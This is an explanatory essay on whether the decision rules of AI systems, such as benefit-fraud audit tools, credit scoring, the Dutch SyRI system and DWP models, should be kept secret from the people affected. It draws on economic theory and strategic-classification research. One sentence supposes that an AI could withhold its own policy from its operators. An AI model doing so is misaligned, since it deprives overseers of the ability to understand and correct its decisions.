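# Whether a powerful AI's policy can or should be kept secret from the people it affects

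## What it means to keep an AI's policy secret

Policy secrecy means withholding from people the rule an AI system uses to make decisions about them. The Dutch and British governments have both done this with software that looks for benefit fraud. Both gave much the same reason, that people who learned how the software works could change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The worry extends beyond fraud to any AI that allocates money, treatment or freedom across a large population. Such an AI relies on some description of how that population behaves. Once people work out how the AI decides, they may behave differently, and the description may stop being true. Keeping the rule secret is one proposed defence. It raises the practical question of whether secrecy keeps the description true, and the moral question of whether the people affected have a right to know the rule anyway.

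### An AI that picks claims to audit

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to several million people but has only enough staff to check a small share of the claims. It uses an AI to select which claims staff will audit, giving it what each claimant declared (earnings, rent, who lives in the household) and whatever other records the agency holds.

Britain is testing a more limited system than the imagined AI, which alone decides who faces an audit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and since 2022 it has rapidly expanded a programme of "Targeted Case Reviews", which check claims at risk of being wrong. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the programme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to identify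 claims for review, and it said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). A month earlier, it had said in a written answer that it uses no AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not begin as a fraud case.

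The AI's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes (here, a claimant's records) into a decision ("audit" or "no audit"). A *randomised policy* sets the probability of an audit for each kind of claim and leaves the individual case to chance. The *affected people* are those whose options, income, liberty or treatment depend on the decisions, including people who never use the system, such as a claimant's children. The *social model* is the system's description of how people behave, which here covers which claimants misstate their earnings, how often, and what signs go with it. Assurances about safety also depend on the social model. If the agency promises that the AI will send very few honest claimants to audit, the promise holds only as long as honest claimants continue to fit that description.

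*Reflexive adaptation* is a change in people's behaviour that the policy itself causes. A claimant adapts in this sense if she starts declaring her income on time because she hears that late declarations attract audits, but not if she declares more income because she found a better job. *Gaming* is reflexive adaptation that wins a better decision without changing what the decision was meant to track. For example, if the AI treats round numbers as suspicious, a claimant who is inventing his rent games the policy by writing £412 instead of £400. The claimant who now declares on time is not gaming it, provided her figures are true. But both claimants make the old social model a little less accurate, and an AI that relies on that model will misjudge them both.

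### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met this problem long before AI. The British economist Charles Goodhart described one version of it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been using monetary targets to guide policy, and the statistical relationships behind those targets had broken down. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that some weakening was unsurprising after an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation but that, remarkably, the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's law, which he meant as a throwaway joke, is that a regularity found in past data tends to break down when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. In the audit case, the regularity might be that false claims tend to contain round numbers, and the pressure begins on the day the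 AI starts to act on it.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that people make decisions based on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the numbers in equations fitted to past behaviour. Forecasters of the time had assumed those numbers would stay the same when they used the equations to predict the effects of different policies. In Lucas's notation, the parameters θ that describe behaviour are a function, θ(λ), of the parameters λ that describe the policy. One of his examples is a tax credit for investment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon hurry to invest while it lasts, but firms that think it is permanent have no such reason to hurry. With plausible figures for interest and depreciation, the first response was about seven times as large as the second at the extremes. The audit AI's data has the same problem, because records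 from the years when clerks chose the audits describe people who expected clerks to choose them.

### What an operator can hide

"The policy" can refer to several things, and an agency can hide or publish each more or less independently. A claimant could do quite different things with each of them.

| What can be hidden | In the audit example | What a claimant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's existence | An AI, and not a clerk, picks the claims | Object to the use of AI at all |
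| Its objective | Recover as much overpaid money as possible per audit | Guess that large payments attract attention |
| Its social model | People with irregular shifts often under-declare in busy months | See what the agency assumes about people like them |
| The rule | Which facts raise a claim's score, and by how much | Change those facts, or how they look on the form |
| The threshold | The score above which a claim goes to audit | Stay just below it |
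| The outcome of a random draw | Which borderline claims chance picked this month | Cheat in a month when no audit is coming |

Real agencies mix these. Since 2021 the DWP has used a model to screen requests for advances, the early payments that support new Universal Credit claimants until their first regular one. Its public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the system exists, what it is for, which team owns it and what general type it is. It is a supervised machine learning classifier, a program that learns from past labelled cases how to sort new ones. Much of the rest is redacted. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted redactions in 17 fields, including how much data the model uses, how the department collects and processes it, and who else receives it. The department relied on an exemption in freedom of information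 law for material whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. It had used the same exemption against an earlier request for details of its anti-fraud models, the subject of the Information Commissioner's Office's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024). Its top official, Sir Peter Schofield, told a committee of MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported.

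The Dutch government made a similar choice about what to disclose with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which compared files from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, allowance or tax fraud. The law behind SyRI listed all 17 categories of data it could use, and the government had to announce the start of each project in its official gazette. The State kept the risk model and its indicators secret. Its stated reason, in the words of The Hague District Court (2020), was that citizens "could then adjust their conduct accordingly". SyRI's results, which have no row in the table, were also kept quiet. The law did not oblige anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and a report on a person could sit in a register for two years without that person's knowledge.

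### Who hides it, and from whom

In both of these cases the *operator*, the body that runs the system and acts on its output, hid the policy. A *developer* can also hide it. A firm that sells an audit system may treat the rule as a trade secret and refuse to show it even to the agency that bought it, which leaves the agency unable to explain its own decisions. Finally, the AI itself could withhold its policy, perhaps from its operators, which raises problems of authority that secrecy by an operator or developer does not.

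It also matters who the policy is kept secret from. An operator can keep a rule secret from claimants but disclose it fully to a court, or to an outside auditor with a duty of confidence, who can then still catch a bad rule. An operator can also report a rule's effects while keeping the rule itself secret. The DWP, for example, has published an analysis of how its advances model treats different groups, which found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. The Dutch State gave even the judges no verifiable information about the SyRI risk model, and the court found that it could not assess what the State told it about the kind of system SyRI was. The court went on to hold that the legislation breached the right to private life, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

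All of this is *opacity* in the sense of deliberate withholding. People also call an AI opaque when nobody, including its makers, can follow how it reaches its outputs, but *inscrutability* is a better name for that problem. In the case of SyRI, the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had warned that users of self-learning systems do not understand why the system finds a link. The government replied that SyRI was not self-learning, and in court the State described it as a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a clerk could follow on paper. If so, the State was withholding something easy to explain. Conversely, a developer can publish every number inside a large neural network and readers may still be unable to tell how it reaches its outputs. Better tools for interpreting AI systems would help with inscrutability, but not with an operator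 who understands the rule and declines to share it.

### The argument for secrecy

Officials who defend a secret rule usually give a single reason, that people would adapt. A full defence needs a good deal more than that. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. People who know the policy adapt to it, and so falsify the social model.
2. People who do not know the policy go on behaving as the model describes.
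3. The policy can stay hidden for as long as the operator needs.
4. No open policy would do as well.
5. No entitlement of the affected people outweighs the gain.

If all five premises hold, the operator may keep the policy secret. The sections below examine each premise in turn. The premises can hold for one layer and fail for another. For example, the reasons for hiding the threshold may not justify hiding the fact that an AI is involved.

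The first premise, which the Dutch State relied on, is plausible but covers only some of the ways a model can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The relationship between the measure and the goal may not hold at extreme values. The regulator's own intervention can change the causes at work, as when someone builds so many windmills that the wind drops. Finally, other people can act on the measure to serve their own goals. What people know about the rule matters only in this last case, so even perfect secrecy would not protect an audit AI from the other three.

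The second premise owes its appeal to the idea, stated in Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), that participants who do not know the metric "cannot game it". But Manheim adds that a hidden metric still changes people's behaviour, because they work towards whatever they think it most likely measures. That can be welcome if they understand the goal and pursue it. Lucas made the more damaging argument that an unannounced policy becomes known gradually, and that any shift in behaviour along the way will be unsystematic and impossible for the forecaster to predict. In the notation above, the secretive operator wants to change λ without changing θ, but Lucas expected θ to change anyway, only less predictably. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". Lucas was writing about national economic policy,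 which affects everyone through prices and taxes. A claimant who has never faced an audit has much less to go on, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to claimants.

The third premise is about how long the secrecy must last. A rule is much easier to keep secret for one round of audits than for ten years while the AI makes decisions every day in front of the people it affects.

In the fourth, an "open" policy need not be the current rule with its details published. The agency could design a different rule on the assumption that everyone will read it, or publish the probabilities of an audit and choose whom to audit at random. Showing that publication would make the current rule less effective does not show that these alternatives would work less well than keeping it secret.

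Assessing the fifth premise requires a figure for the gain from secrecy, which operators rarely supply. The DWP has come closest. According to a letter from Schofield that Trendall quotes, its advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years by picking out around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That figure covers the whole model, and the letter does not separate out the part that depends on the redactions. If publication made the model useless, the department would lose that direct saving, and perhaps more if organised fraudsters took advantage. The National Audit Office put suspected fraud at between £98 million and £147 million in the first year and a half after applications for advances moved online, before the model existed. Whichever figure is right has to be weighed against what the affected people are owed, which could be an explanation, a chance to contest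 the decision, or a say in whether the agency may keep such secrets at all.

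## How hiding a rule can stop people adapting to it

Teachers keep exam questions secret until the exam. A pupil who knew the questions could memorise the answers and skip the rest of the course, so her mark would be a poor guide to what she had learned. If she knows only the syllabus, she has to study most of it. In this case, the first two premises of the argument for secrecy look sound: people who know a rule adapt to it, and people who don't know it carry on in a way that keeps the measure accurate.

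### Secret metrics and late choices

In a 2023 version of the paper on metrics, Manheim described when a "secret metric" of this kind works. People must understand the goal, and the metric must be hard to guess. Secrecy is most useful when the designer has already looked for ways to game the metric and cannot remove them. It also suits an operator who only wants to measure people and does not need to motivate them, especially if those people never have to see their results. An audit AI meets some of these conditions, because claimants know they should report their income truthfully and the agency wants to find errors, not to reward good form-filling. But a claimant who faces an audit learns something about her result.

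Manheim also lists the drawbacks of secrecy. As people receive rewards, they work out what earned them, so a secret metric works best if the operator uses it once and then changes it, as examiners change their questions every year. Even then, pupils who know what kinds of question usually come up have an unfair advantage. An operator who must give people quick and regular feedback will struggle to keep the metric secret. Participants may also persuade staff to reveal the metric or to cheat. And people tend to see a secret metric as less fair, which damages trust.

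In a related method, *post hoc specification*, the operator chooses the metric only after people have acted. The benefits agency might announce forty facts it could use and set their weights after the year's claims are in. Nobody can leak weights that do not exist yet, and the agency can ignore any fact that claimants have obviously manipulated. Manheim prefers limited versions like this one, ideally with an outside party making the choice, because an operator with no limits can pick whichever metric justifies a decision it has already made. Even the limited version delays feedback, and people may think it unfair.

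### Hiding the rule and retraining it

Companies often hide a rule and periodically retrain it on new data, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) call the "industry approach" in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Secrecy slows people's adaptation to the rule, and retraining corrects for the adaptation that still happens.

The weakness of retraining is that it relies on people continuing to behave as they did under the previous rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the same paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight simulated a rule that scored people on three behaviours. The first version relied on the behaviour that best predicted the right decision, which was also the easiest to fake. People faked it, and the squared error rose from 0.25 in the training data to about 4,200 in use. The retrained rule gave that behaviour almost no weight, so people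 stopped faking it. That made it a good predictor again, and the next round of retraining restored its weight. After a thousand rounds the rule was still swinging back and forth, though every version had looked accurate on its own training data.

The researchers chose the numbers in this simulation to make manipulation matter a great deal, and in other cases retraining settles down. The simulated people also learned each new rule immediately, which secrecy is meant to prevent. A firm that hides its rule would probably see slower swings, though it might also get less warning before people discover how to exploit the current version.

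### An experiment in Nairobi

The best evidence on whether secrecy works on real people comes from a field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. It imitated "digital credit", small loans that companies grant based on how applicants use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people instead. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charge, and gave each participant a new challenge every week.

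In some weeks participants earned a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could measure their normal behaviour. In others the app paid them for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, so the researchers could measure how hard that behaviour was to fake. In their model, a person who changes a behaviour by *d* actions gains β*d*, where β is the payment per action, and puts in effort worth ½*cd*², where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The person does best by choosing *d* = β/*c*. The researchers estimated *c* at about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so an extra cent per action should produce about 29 more texts a week but only two more calls.

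In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of a target type, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule was a common statistical model that treats people's behaviour as fixed. The researchers designed the *strategy-robust* rule for people who would know the rule and respond to it, using the estimates of *c* to predict how. For income, the standard rule paid people more for making calls and receiving texts, and less for sending texts. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are hard to fake, and cut the weight on sending texts by almost three-quarters.

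The researchers also chose at random who would see the rule. Participants with a hidden rule learned only the target and the reward. The others saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to find out how much they would earn with different phone habits (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target.

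The table shows the typical error across all targets, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid given their true characteristics.

| | Hidden rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule instead would have produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The 2020 version of the paper put this figure at about 8%. The strategy-robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. The 9.3% figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

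These results support the first premise. When participants could see the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when they could not.

The second premise is less well supported if it means that people carry on as before, because many participants changed their behaviour even when the rule was hidden. They often guessed wrong, and about a fifth of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction by a statistically significant margin. But the wrong guesses did little damage. When the standard rule was hidden, its error was only about 3% higher than in weeks when participants had no reason to change anything, and that gap could be due to chance. The *price of opacity*, the error when people respond to a guess minus the error when they respond to the published rule, was therefore negative for both kinds of rule, meaning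 that hiding either one reduced error.

But the experiment tested secrecy under favorable conditions. Each challenge lasted only a week, and the researchers deliberately limited what participants could learn from one week to the next. The 23% figure is also an average over very different targets, some of which are themselves phone habits, such as how many texts a person normally received. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, and the sample was too small to distinguish that from no effect.

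### When uncertainty itself deters people

Secrecy can protect a rule by causing people to guess it wrongly, and also by making it risky to game. The model behind the Nairobi experiment leaves out this risk because it assumes that people care only about their expected payment. Under that assumption, someone who is unsure of the weights but right on average would game a hidden rule as much as a published one. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a person who dislikes risk would game the hidden rule less.

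*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, models an employee who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which she finds easier. If her employer publishes how much each task counts towards her pay, she can concentrate on whichever gives her the better return. If the employer leaves her unsure which task will count for more, she has a reason to work on both as insurance. This works well when the employer needs both tasks done and the employee has only a slight preference between them. But it also exposes her to more risk, so the employer has to pay her more. A benefits agency that hides its rule also puts risk on claimants, but it does not have to compensate them.

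Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, as Edward Lazear showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Suppose ten police cars each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $5 a mile to a driver. If the fine is $100 and the police hide their positions, the expected fine is $10 a mile, so the driver obeys the limit everywhere. If they announce their positions, he slows down only on the ten miles they watch. But if the fine is $30, the expected fine under secrecy is only $3 a mile, so he speeds everywhere. Announcing the positions would slow him down on the ten watched miles. Lazear similarly concluded that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard what the test will cover, and be vaguer with those who learn easily.

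An agency with few auditors and small penalties might get more honest claims by announcing which kinds of claim it will check. The driver in Lazear's model knows the size of the fine and the number of police cars, and lacks only their positions that day. The model therefore supports hiding the outcome of a random draw, which an agency can do while publishing the odds of an audit.

### Tax-audit scores in the United States

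The US Internal Revenue Service uses a scoring formula, known as DIF, to help decide which tax returns to audit, and it keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's score secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, contrast this with credit scores, which people can look up. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques and guidelines if disclosing them could reasonably be expected to help people get round the law. In 2012 a federal judge in California accepted that taxpayers who knew their DIF scores might find ways to lower them and avoid an audit.

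Cofone and Strandburg trace a second argument for this secrecy to the legal scholars Bernard Harcourt and Tal Zarsky. If the IRS concentrates on certain kinds of taxpayer and the criteria become public, everyone else learns that they can cheat with little risk, like Lazear's driver on a road he knows the police are not watching. They can use this information without disguising anything on their tax returns. This may be the stronger reason for hiding audit scores, because a taxpayer whose return looks suspicious may find that hard to change, while one whose return looks safe only has to start cheating.

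### Which rules people can exploit

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think that officials and companies overstate the danger of gaming. Most decision rules rely on *proxies*, facts that stand in for something the decision-maker cannot observe directly. Whether disclosure leads to harmful gaming depends on how closely the proxy follows the real target, how easily people can change the proxy, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision. The risk differs across three of their examples.

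| Proxy | Does it follow the target closely? | Can people change it? | Would that lead to a wrong decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, for a job stocking shelves | Loosely, since short workers reach low shelves easily | No | Does not arise |
| Buying a plane ticket at the last minute with cash, as a sign of drug smuggling | Loosely, since innocent travellers do it too | Yes, at some cost | Yes, the smuggler escapes notice |
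| Paying debts on time, for a loan | Closely | Yes, with effort | No, the borrower has become a better risk |

Only the plane ticket meets all the conditions for disclosure to do harm. Even then, a smuggler who books two weeks ahead with a credit card leaves more of a trail. If that worries him enough, he will keep paying cash and disclosure will change little. Disclosing a rule about height creates no risk of gaming, and it lets a short applicant argue that height should not matter. The weight on texts in the Nairobi experiment is closer to the plane ticket, because sending fewer texts is easy and does not make anyone richer.

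Cofone and Strandburg add that people need to know how a rule combines its proxies before they can game it effectively. The Nairobi results support this, since participants who knew the target but not the weights often guessed wrong. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complex rules to be hard to game even after disclosure, because a person may have to change many things at once. That is less reassuring now than in 2019, because people can ask an AI system to work out the easiest set of changes.

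The three conditions leave out two kinds of change that matter to an operator who relies on a social model. First, a taxpayer who learns that she is safe may start to cheat. The conditions don't cover her because she changes no proxy, but the formula then misjudges her. Second, harmless adaptation also makes the old model less accurate, as when borrowers start paying their debts on time because the rule rewards it, or claimants start declaring on time.

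### Responses that need no knowledge of the rule

Suppose a city uses an AI to time its traffic lights and keeps the rule secret. The AI gives longer green lights to a road that has been quiet. Drivers notice that the road has become faster and switch to it, until it is no quicker than the others. They can do this without knowing how the AI works, or even that there is one. The AI's description of how people drive is now wrong, although nobody has leaked or guessed the rule.

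A policy can change what people do by changing what they believe about the rule, or by changing the circumstances in which they act. Secrecy can block only the first kind of change. In an example from Manheim's original paper, pupils who sit at the front of a class tend to get better marks. If the teacher announces that marks will depend on where pupils sit, they will compete for the front row, and keeping the plan secret would prevent that. But if the teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, the link between seats and marks will probably disappear even if no pupil learns why they were moved.

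The audit AI could have the same problem. Suppose its secret rule sends many shift workers to audit, and each audit means hours of paperwork and a delayed payment. Some shift workers give up claiming and others look for jobs with regular hours, even if they don't know why they were audited. The shift workers who still claim may misstate their earnings more or less often than those in the AI's training data. If so, the AI will misjudge them until the agency collects new data.

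## How hiding a rule can make its decisions worse

Lenders in the United States keep their credit-scoring formulas secret, yet there is plenty of advice online about raising a credit score. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use this example to challenge the idea behind the second premise, that people who do not know a rule carry on as before. They argue that people try to work out the rule and adapt to their guess, as many participants in Nairobi did when the rule was hidden from them.

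An operator that publishes its rule can predict roughly how people will respond, because it knows what they know about the rule. If it hides the rule, people act on their own beliefs about it, which the operator cannot observe. The operator may then misjudge people it would have judged correctly if they had known the rule.

### A lender with a secret cutoff

*Strategic classification* is the study of how to sort people, for example into "approve" and "refuse", when they can change the facts that the sorting relies on. In Moritz Hardt and colleagues' 2016 version, the decision-maker publishes a rule first. Each person then makes the change that will get her approved with the least effort or expense, if approval is worth it to her. The decision-maker anticipates this and chooses the rule that will produce the fewest errors once everyone has responded.

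Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score, and applicants who start with 650 or more are good risks. Anyone can add up to 50 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, which make them no more likely to repay. If the lender announces a cutoff of 650, applicants who start at 600 will raise their scores to 650 and get loans they shouldn't have. A cutoff of 700 solves the problem, because every qualified applicant can reach 700 and nobody who starts below 650 can. Qualified applicants who start below 700 have to waste effort on the tricks, but the lender makes no mistakes.

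Now suppose the lender keeps the cutoff of 700 secret, and applicants believe it is 690. Those who start between 650 and 689 raise their scores to 690 and stop. Those who start between 690 and 699 think they have already passed and do nothing. The lender refuses both groups, so no qualified applicant who starts below 700 gets a loan.

If applicants believe the cutoff is 710, the lender makes far fewer bad decisions. Applicants who start between 660 and 699 raise their scores to 710 and get their loans. The only qualified applicants the lender refuses are those who start between 650 and 659, who think 710 is out of reach and don't try.

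If the cutoff is 700, guessing one point too low would do as much damage as guessing ten points too low, since applicants who stop at 699 also fail. This assumes that people do only as much as they think they need to. A cautious applicant who believed the cutoff was 690 might reach 700 to be safe and get the loan.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure the damage with the price of opacity, which was negative in Nairobi. If err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the real rule f misjudges when they respond to their guess f̂, the price is:

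err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, five at each score from 600 to 799. If it publishes its cutoff of 700, it makes no errors. If it hides the cutoff and applicants guess 690, it wrongly refuses 250 people. Its error rate rises by 25 percentage points, so the price of opacity is 0.25. If they guess 710, it wrongly refuses 50 people, and the price of opacity is 0.05.

Hiding a rule can make its decisions much worse even when the guess is nearly right. Cutoffs of 690 and 700 give different decisions only for scores from 690 to 699, and only 50 applicants start there. But people who respond to a cutoff gather just above it, so another 200 qualified applicants move into that range. Ghalme and colleagues use the term *enlargement set* for everyone who would get a different decision depending on whether they responded to the real rule or to the guess. Here it contains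 250 people. They proved that, in their model, all the people in this set would be approved if they knew the rule and are refused when they have to guess.

Those refusals are not all mistakes. If the open rule would have wrongly approved someone, refusing her corrects an error. The price of opacity is therefore the share of people who are in the enlargement set and qualified, minus the share who are in it and unqualified. Since every unqualified person in the set is someone the open rule misjudges, there can be no more of them than the open rule has errors. It follows that secrecy must add errors overall if the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the number of people the open rule misjudges. Ghalme and colleagues write this condition as:

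P(E) > 2 err(f*, f*) + 2ε₁

P(E) is the share of people in the enlargement set, and err(f*, f*) is the error of the best possible open rule. The last term, ε₁, is the extra error of the rule the lender learned from limited data. For example, if the lender's open rule would misjudge 3% of applicants, secrecy is sure to do harm when it changes the decision for more than 6% of them. A smaller enlargement set can also do harm if most of the people in it are qualified.

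### Simulated loan applicants

To see how much hiding a rule might worsen its decisions, Ghalme and colleagues first simulated a population whose scores followed a bell curve. People above the average were qualified, and everyone could raise their score by up to two standard deviations. Each person saw the secret rule's decisions about some other people and used a standard learning method to guess the rule.

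When people had only a few examples to learn from, secrecy added about 0.5 to the rule's error rate. Almost half of this population was qualified but had to raise their scores to pass, so the secret rule was refusing nearly all of them. The added error fell as people saw more examples, but it levelled off near 0.3 after about 100. People's guesses had been almost perfect since about 30 examples, so, as with the lender, slightly wrong guesses were enough to cause many wrong decisions.

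A second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. The researchers built a robust rule from six facts about each applicant, such as available credit and the number of recent credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew this rule and responded to it, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who never respond. When they had to guess the rule from a few examples, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew it. The gap was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 examples, far more than anyone could collect from friends. With around 1,000 examples, most applicants who changed something moved in the right direction, but many didn't reach the cutoff.

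Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what applicants would learn from their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan with her true details. But because all except one of her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her details and lost the loan. Another could have met the rule with reasonable effort, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused about half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have approved. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to people who know few others in the same position.

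The loan requests and friendships were real, but the responses were simulated. A request counted as "qualified" if Prosper's system had given it a good credit grade, which is a prediction and may be wrong.

A more important limitation is that the simulated lender designs its rule for people who know it and then hides it from them. Ghalme and colleagues call this firm "optimistic" because it hopes that people's guesses will be close enough. They argue that almost all available methods for building robust rules assumed that people know the rule, so a firm that wanted both robustness and secrecy would probably use one of these methods and hide the result. But a firm that trusted secrecy to stop people adapting would have little reason to build a robust rule.

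### When people remember old rules

The lender in these experiments sets one rule and never changes it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who judges people one after another and can change the rule each time. People cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as university applicants may know the cutoffs from previous years. They respond to a weighted average of those earlier rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people's memories are. If it is close to 0, they respond almost entirely to the most recent rule, and if it is close to 1, they give old and new rules almost equal weight.

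Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1−γ) in some cases and by about *k*_in in others.

The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of past rules that shape people's expectations, so it is 10 when γ is 0.9. For example, a university that has long favoured applicants who submit an extra essay might discover that an extra maths course is a better sign of ability and secretly switch. Able applicants with time for only one would keep writing essays, and the university would turn them down. If γ is 0.9, it would take seven rounds of decisions for the new rule to outweigh all the old ones in applicants' minds. If γ is 0.99, it would take 69. If the university announced the change, applicants could switch immediately.

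The other factor, *k*_in, is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can turn into the same final profile. It limits what the decision-maker can learn from its mistakes. Under an open rule, someone who can't get approved has no reason to change her profile, so the decision-maker sees her true one. If it later finds out that she was qualified, it knows what kind of person it misjudged. If the rule is hidden, she has to guess, and may change her profile and still be rejected. The decision-maker then sees a profile that up to *k*_in kinds of people could have produced, and doesn't know which kind to treat differently next time.

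These results are for the worst-case sequence of people, and they assume that at least one of the rules under consideration would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. Ordinary applicants may cause far fewer errors. The *k*_in factor can also arise under an open rule, if people who cannot succeed change their details anyway.

However, the people in this model learn every past rule exactly and always choose what has worked best on average. Shao and colleagues show that if people instead use some common methods of trial and error, the number of mistakes can grow without limit, even when the decision-maker has only two rules to choose from.

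The model also gives a reason to doubt the "industry approach" of hiding a rule and retraining it, because each time the firm changes its rule, people are still responding to earlier versions. The severity of this problem depends on how people guess the hidden rule, and researchers have not agreed on how to model that, according to Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*.

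### When secrecy discourages people from improving

Secrecy can also harm the decision-maker when nobody tries to guess the rule. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented people but cannot observe talent directly. The firm looks at education, which makes people more productive and which talented people can get more easily. It also looks at a trait that is more common among talented people but does not improve their work, such as wearing glasses. Applicants know that education counts. If the firm keeps the other trait secret, they cannot tell which of many possible traits it is, so they do not try to acquire it.

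Secrecy keeps the trait useful, because everyone would acquire it if the firm revealed it. But the secret trait also helps talented applicants get hired without an education. If it stopped working, they would need some other way to stand out.

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented, and the firm pays a salary of £30,000. Without education, a talented worker produces £48,000 and the others produce nothing. Education adds £9,000 to anyone's output, and it costs a talented person £15,000 and anyone else £33,000. 70% of talented applicants have the secret trait, as do 30% of the others. These figures are invented, but they fit the model's assumptions.

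If the firm keeps the trait secret, it hires everyone who has it, 35 talented people and 15 others, and makes a profit of £180,000. Nobody gets an education, because a talented applicant without one has a 70% chance of the salary, worth £21,000 on average. Even if education guaranteed her the job, she would have only £15,000 left after paying for it. If the firm reveals the trait, all the talented applicants get an education and nobody else does, because education would cost the others more than the salary. The firm then hires exactly the 50 people it wants and makes a profit of £1.35 million.

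Wang and colleagues found that disclosing the rule always benefits the firm when it leads talented applicants, and only them, to get an education that nobody was getting before. If disclosure leads both talented applicants and the others to get educated, the firm gains only if education raises productivity enough to make up for losing the trait as a signal. The firm never gains if disclosure leaves everyone's choice about education unchanged, or if the talented applicants were all getting educated anyway and disclosure only draws in more of the others.

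Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the firm prefers to disclose its rule, applicants as a group would prefer secrecy. In the example, disclosure reduces applicants' combined benefit, after paying for education, from £1.5 million to £750,000. An operator can therefore want to disclose a rule when the people it affects would prefer secrecy, or want to hide one when they would prefer disclosure.

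The model is of little use to an operator whose rule relies only on things people cannot usefully improve. But a benefits agency wants claimants to report income changes promptly. If a hidden pattern in the data lets the agency spot errors without relying on prompt reports, and claimants know that prompt reporting counts for little, they have less reason to report promptly.

### Freelancers with a hidden rating

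There is little evidence from people who have lived under a secret rule for a long time. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying freelancers on an online labour platform, using interviews, archives and observation as a registered user. The platform's original rating system was open, and freelancers gamed it so successfully that almost all of them had close to five stars. The ratings no longer helped the platform match clients with freelancers, as Rahman explained in a summary for Marxist Sociology, so it replaced them with a score from a hidden algorithm.

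Freelancers now saw their scores rise, fall or stay the same at the end of a project without knowing why. Even the most successful could not work out the criteria. Those who thought they had struggled to confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or other freelancers had seen it behave differently.

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others cut back what they did on the platform. Their reactions depended on how well they were doing, how much they needed the platform for work and whether their scores had dropped. Some who depended on it and had lost points tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, although the platform could suspend them for this. Others looked for work elsewhere. The platform earned nothing from private deals and presumably got no information from them about how well the freelancers had worked.

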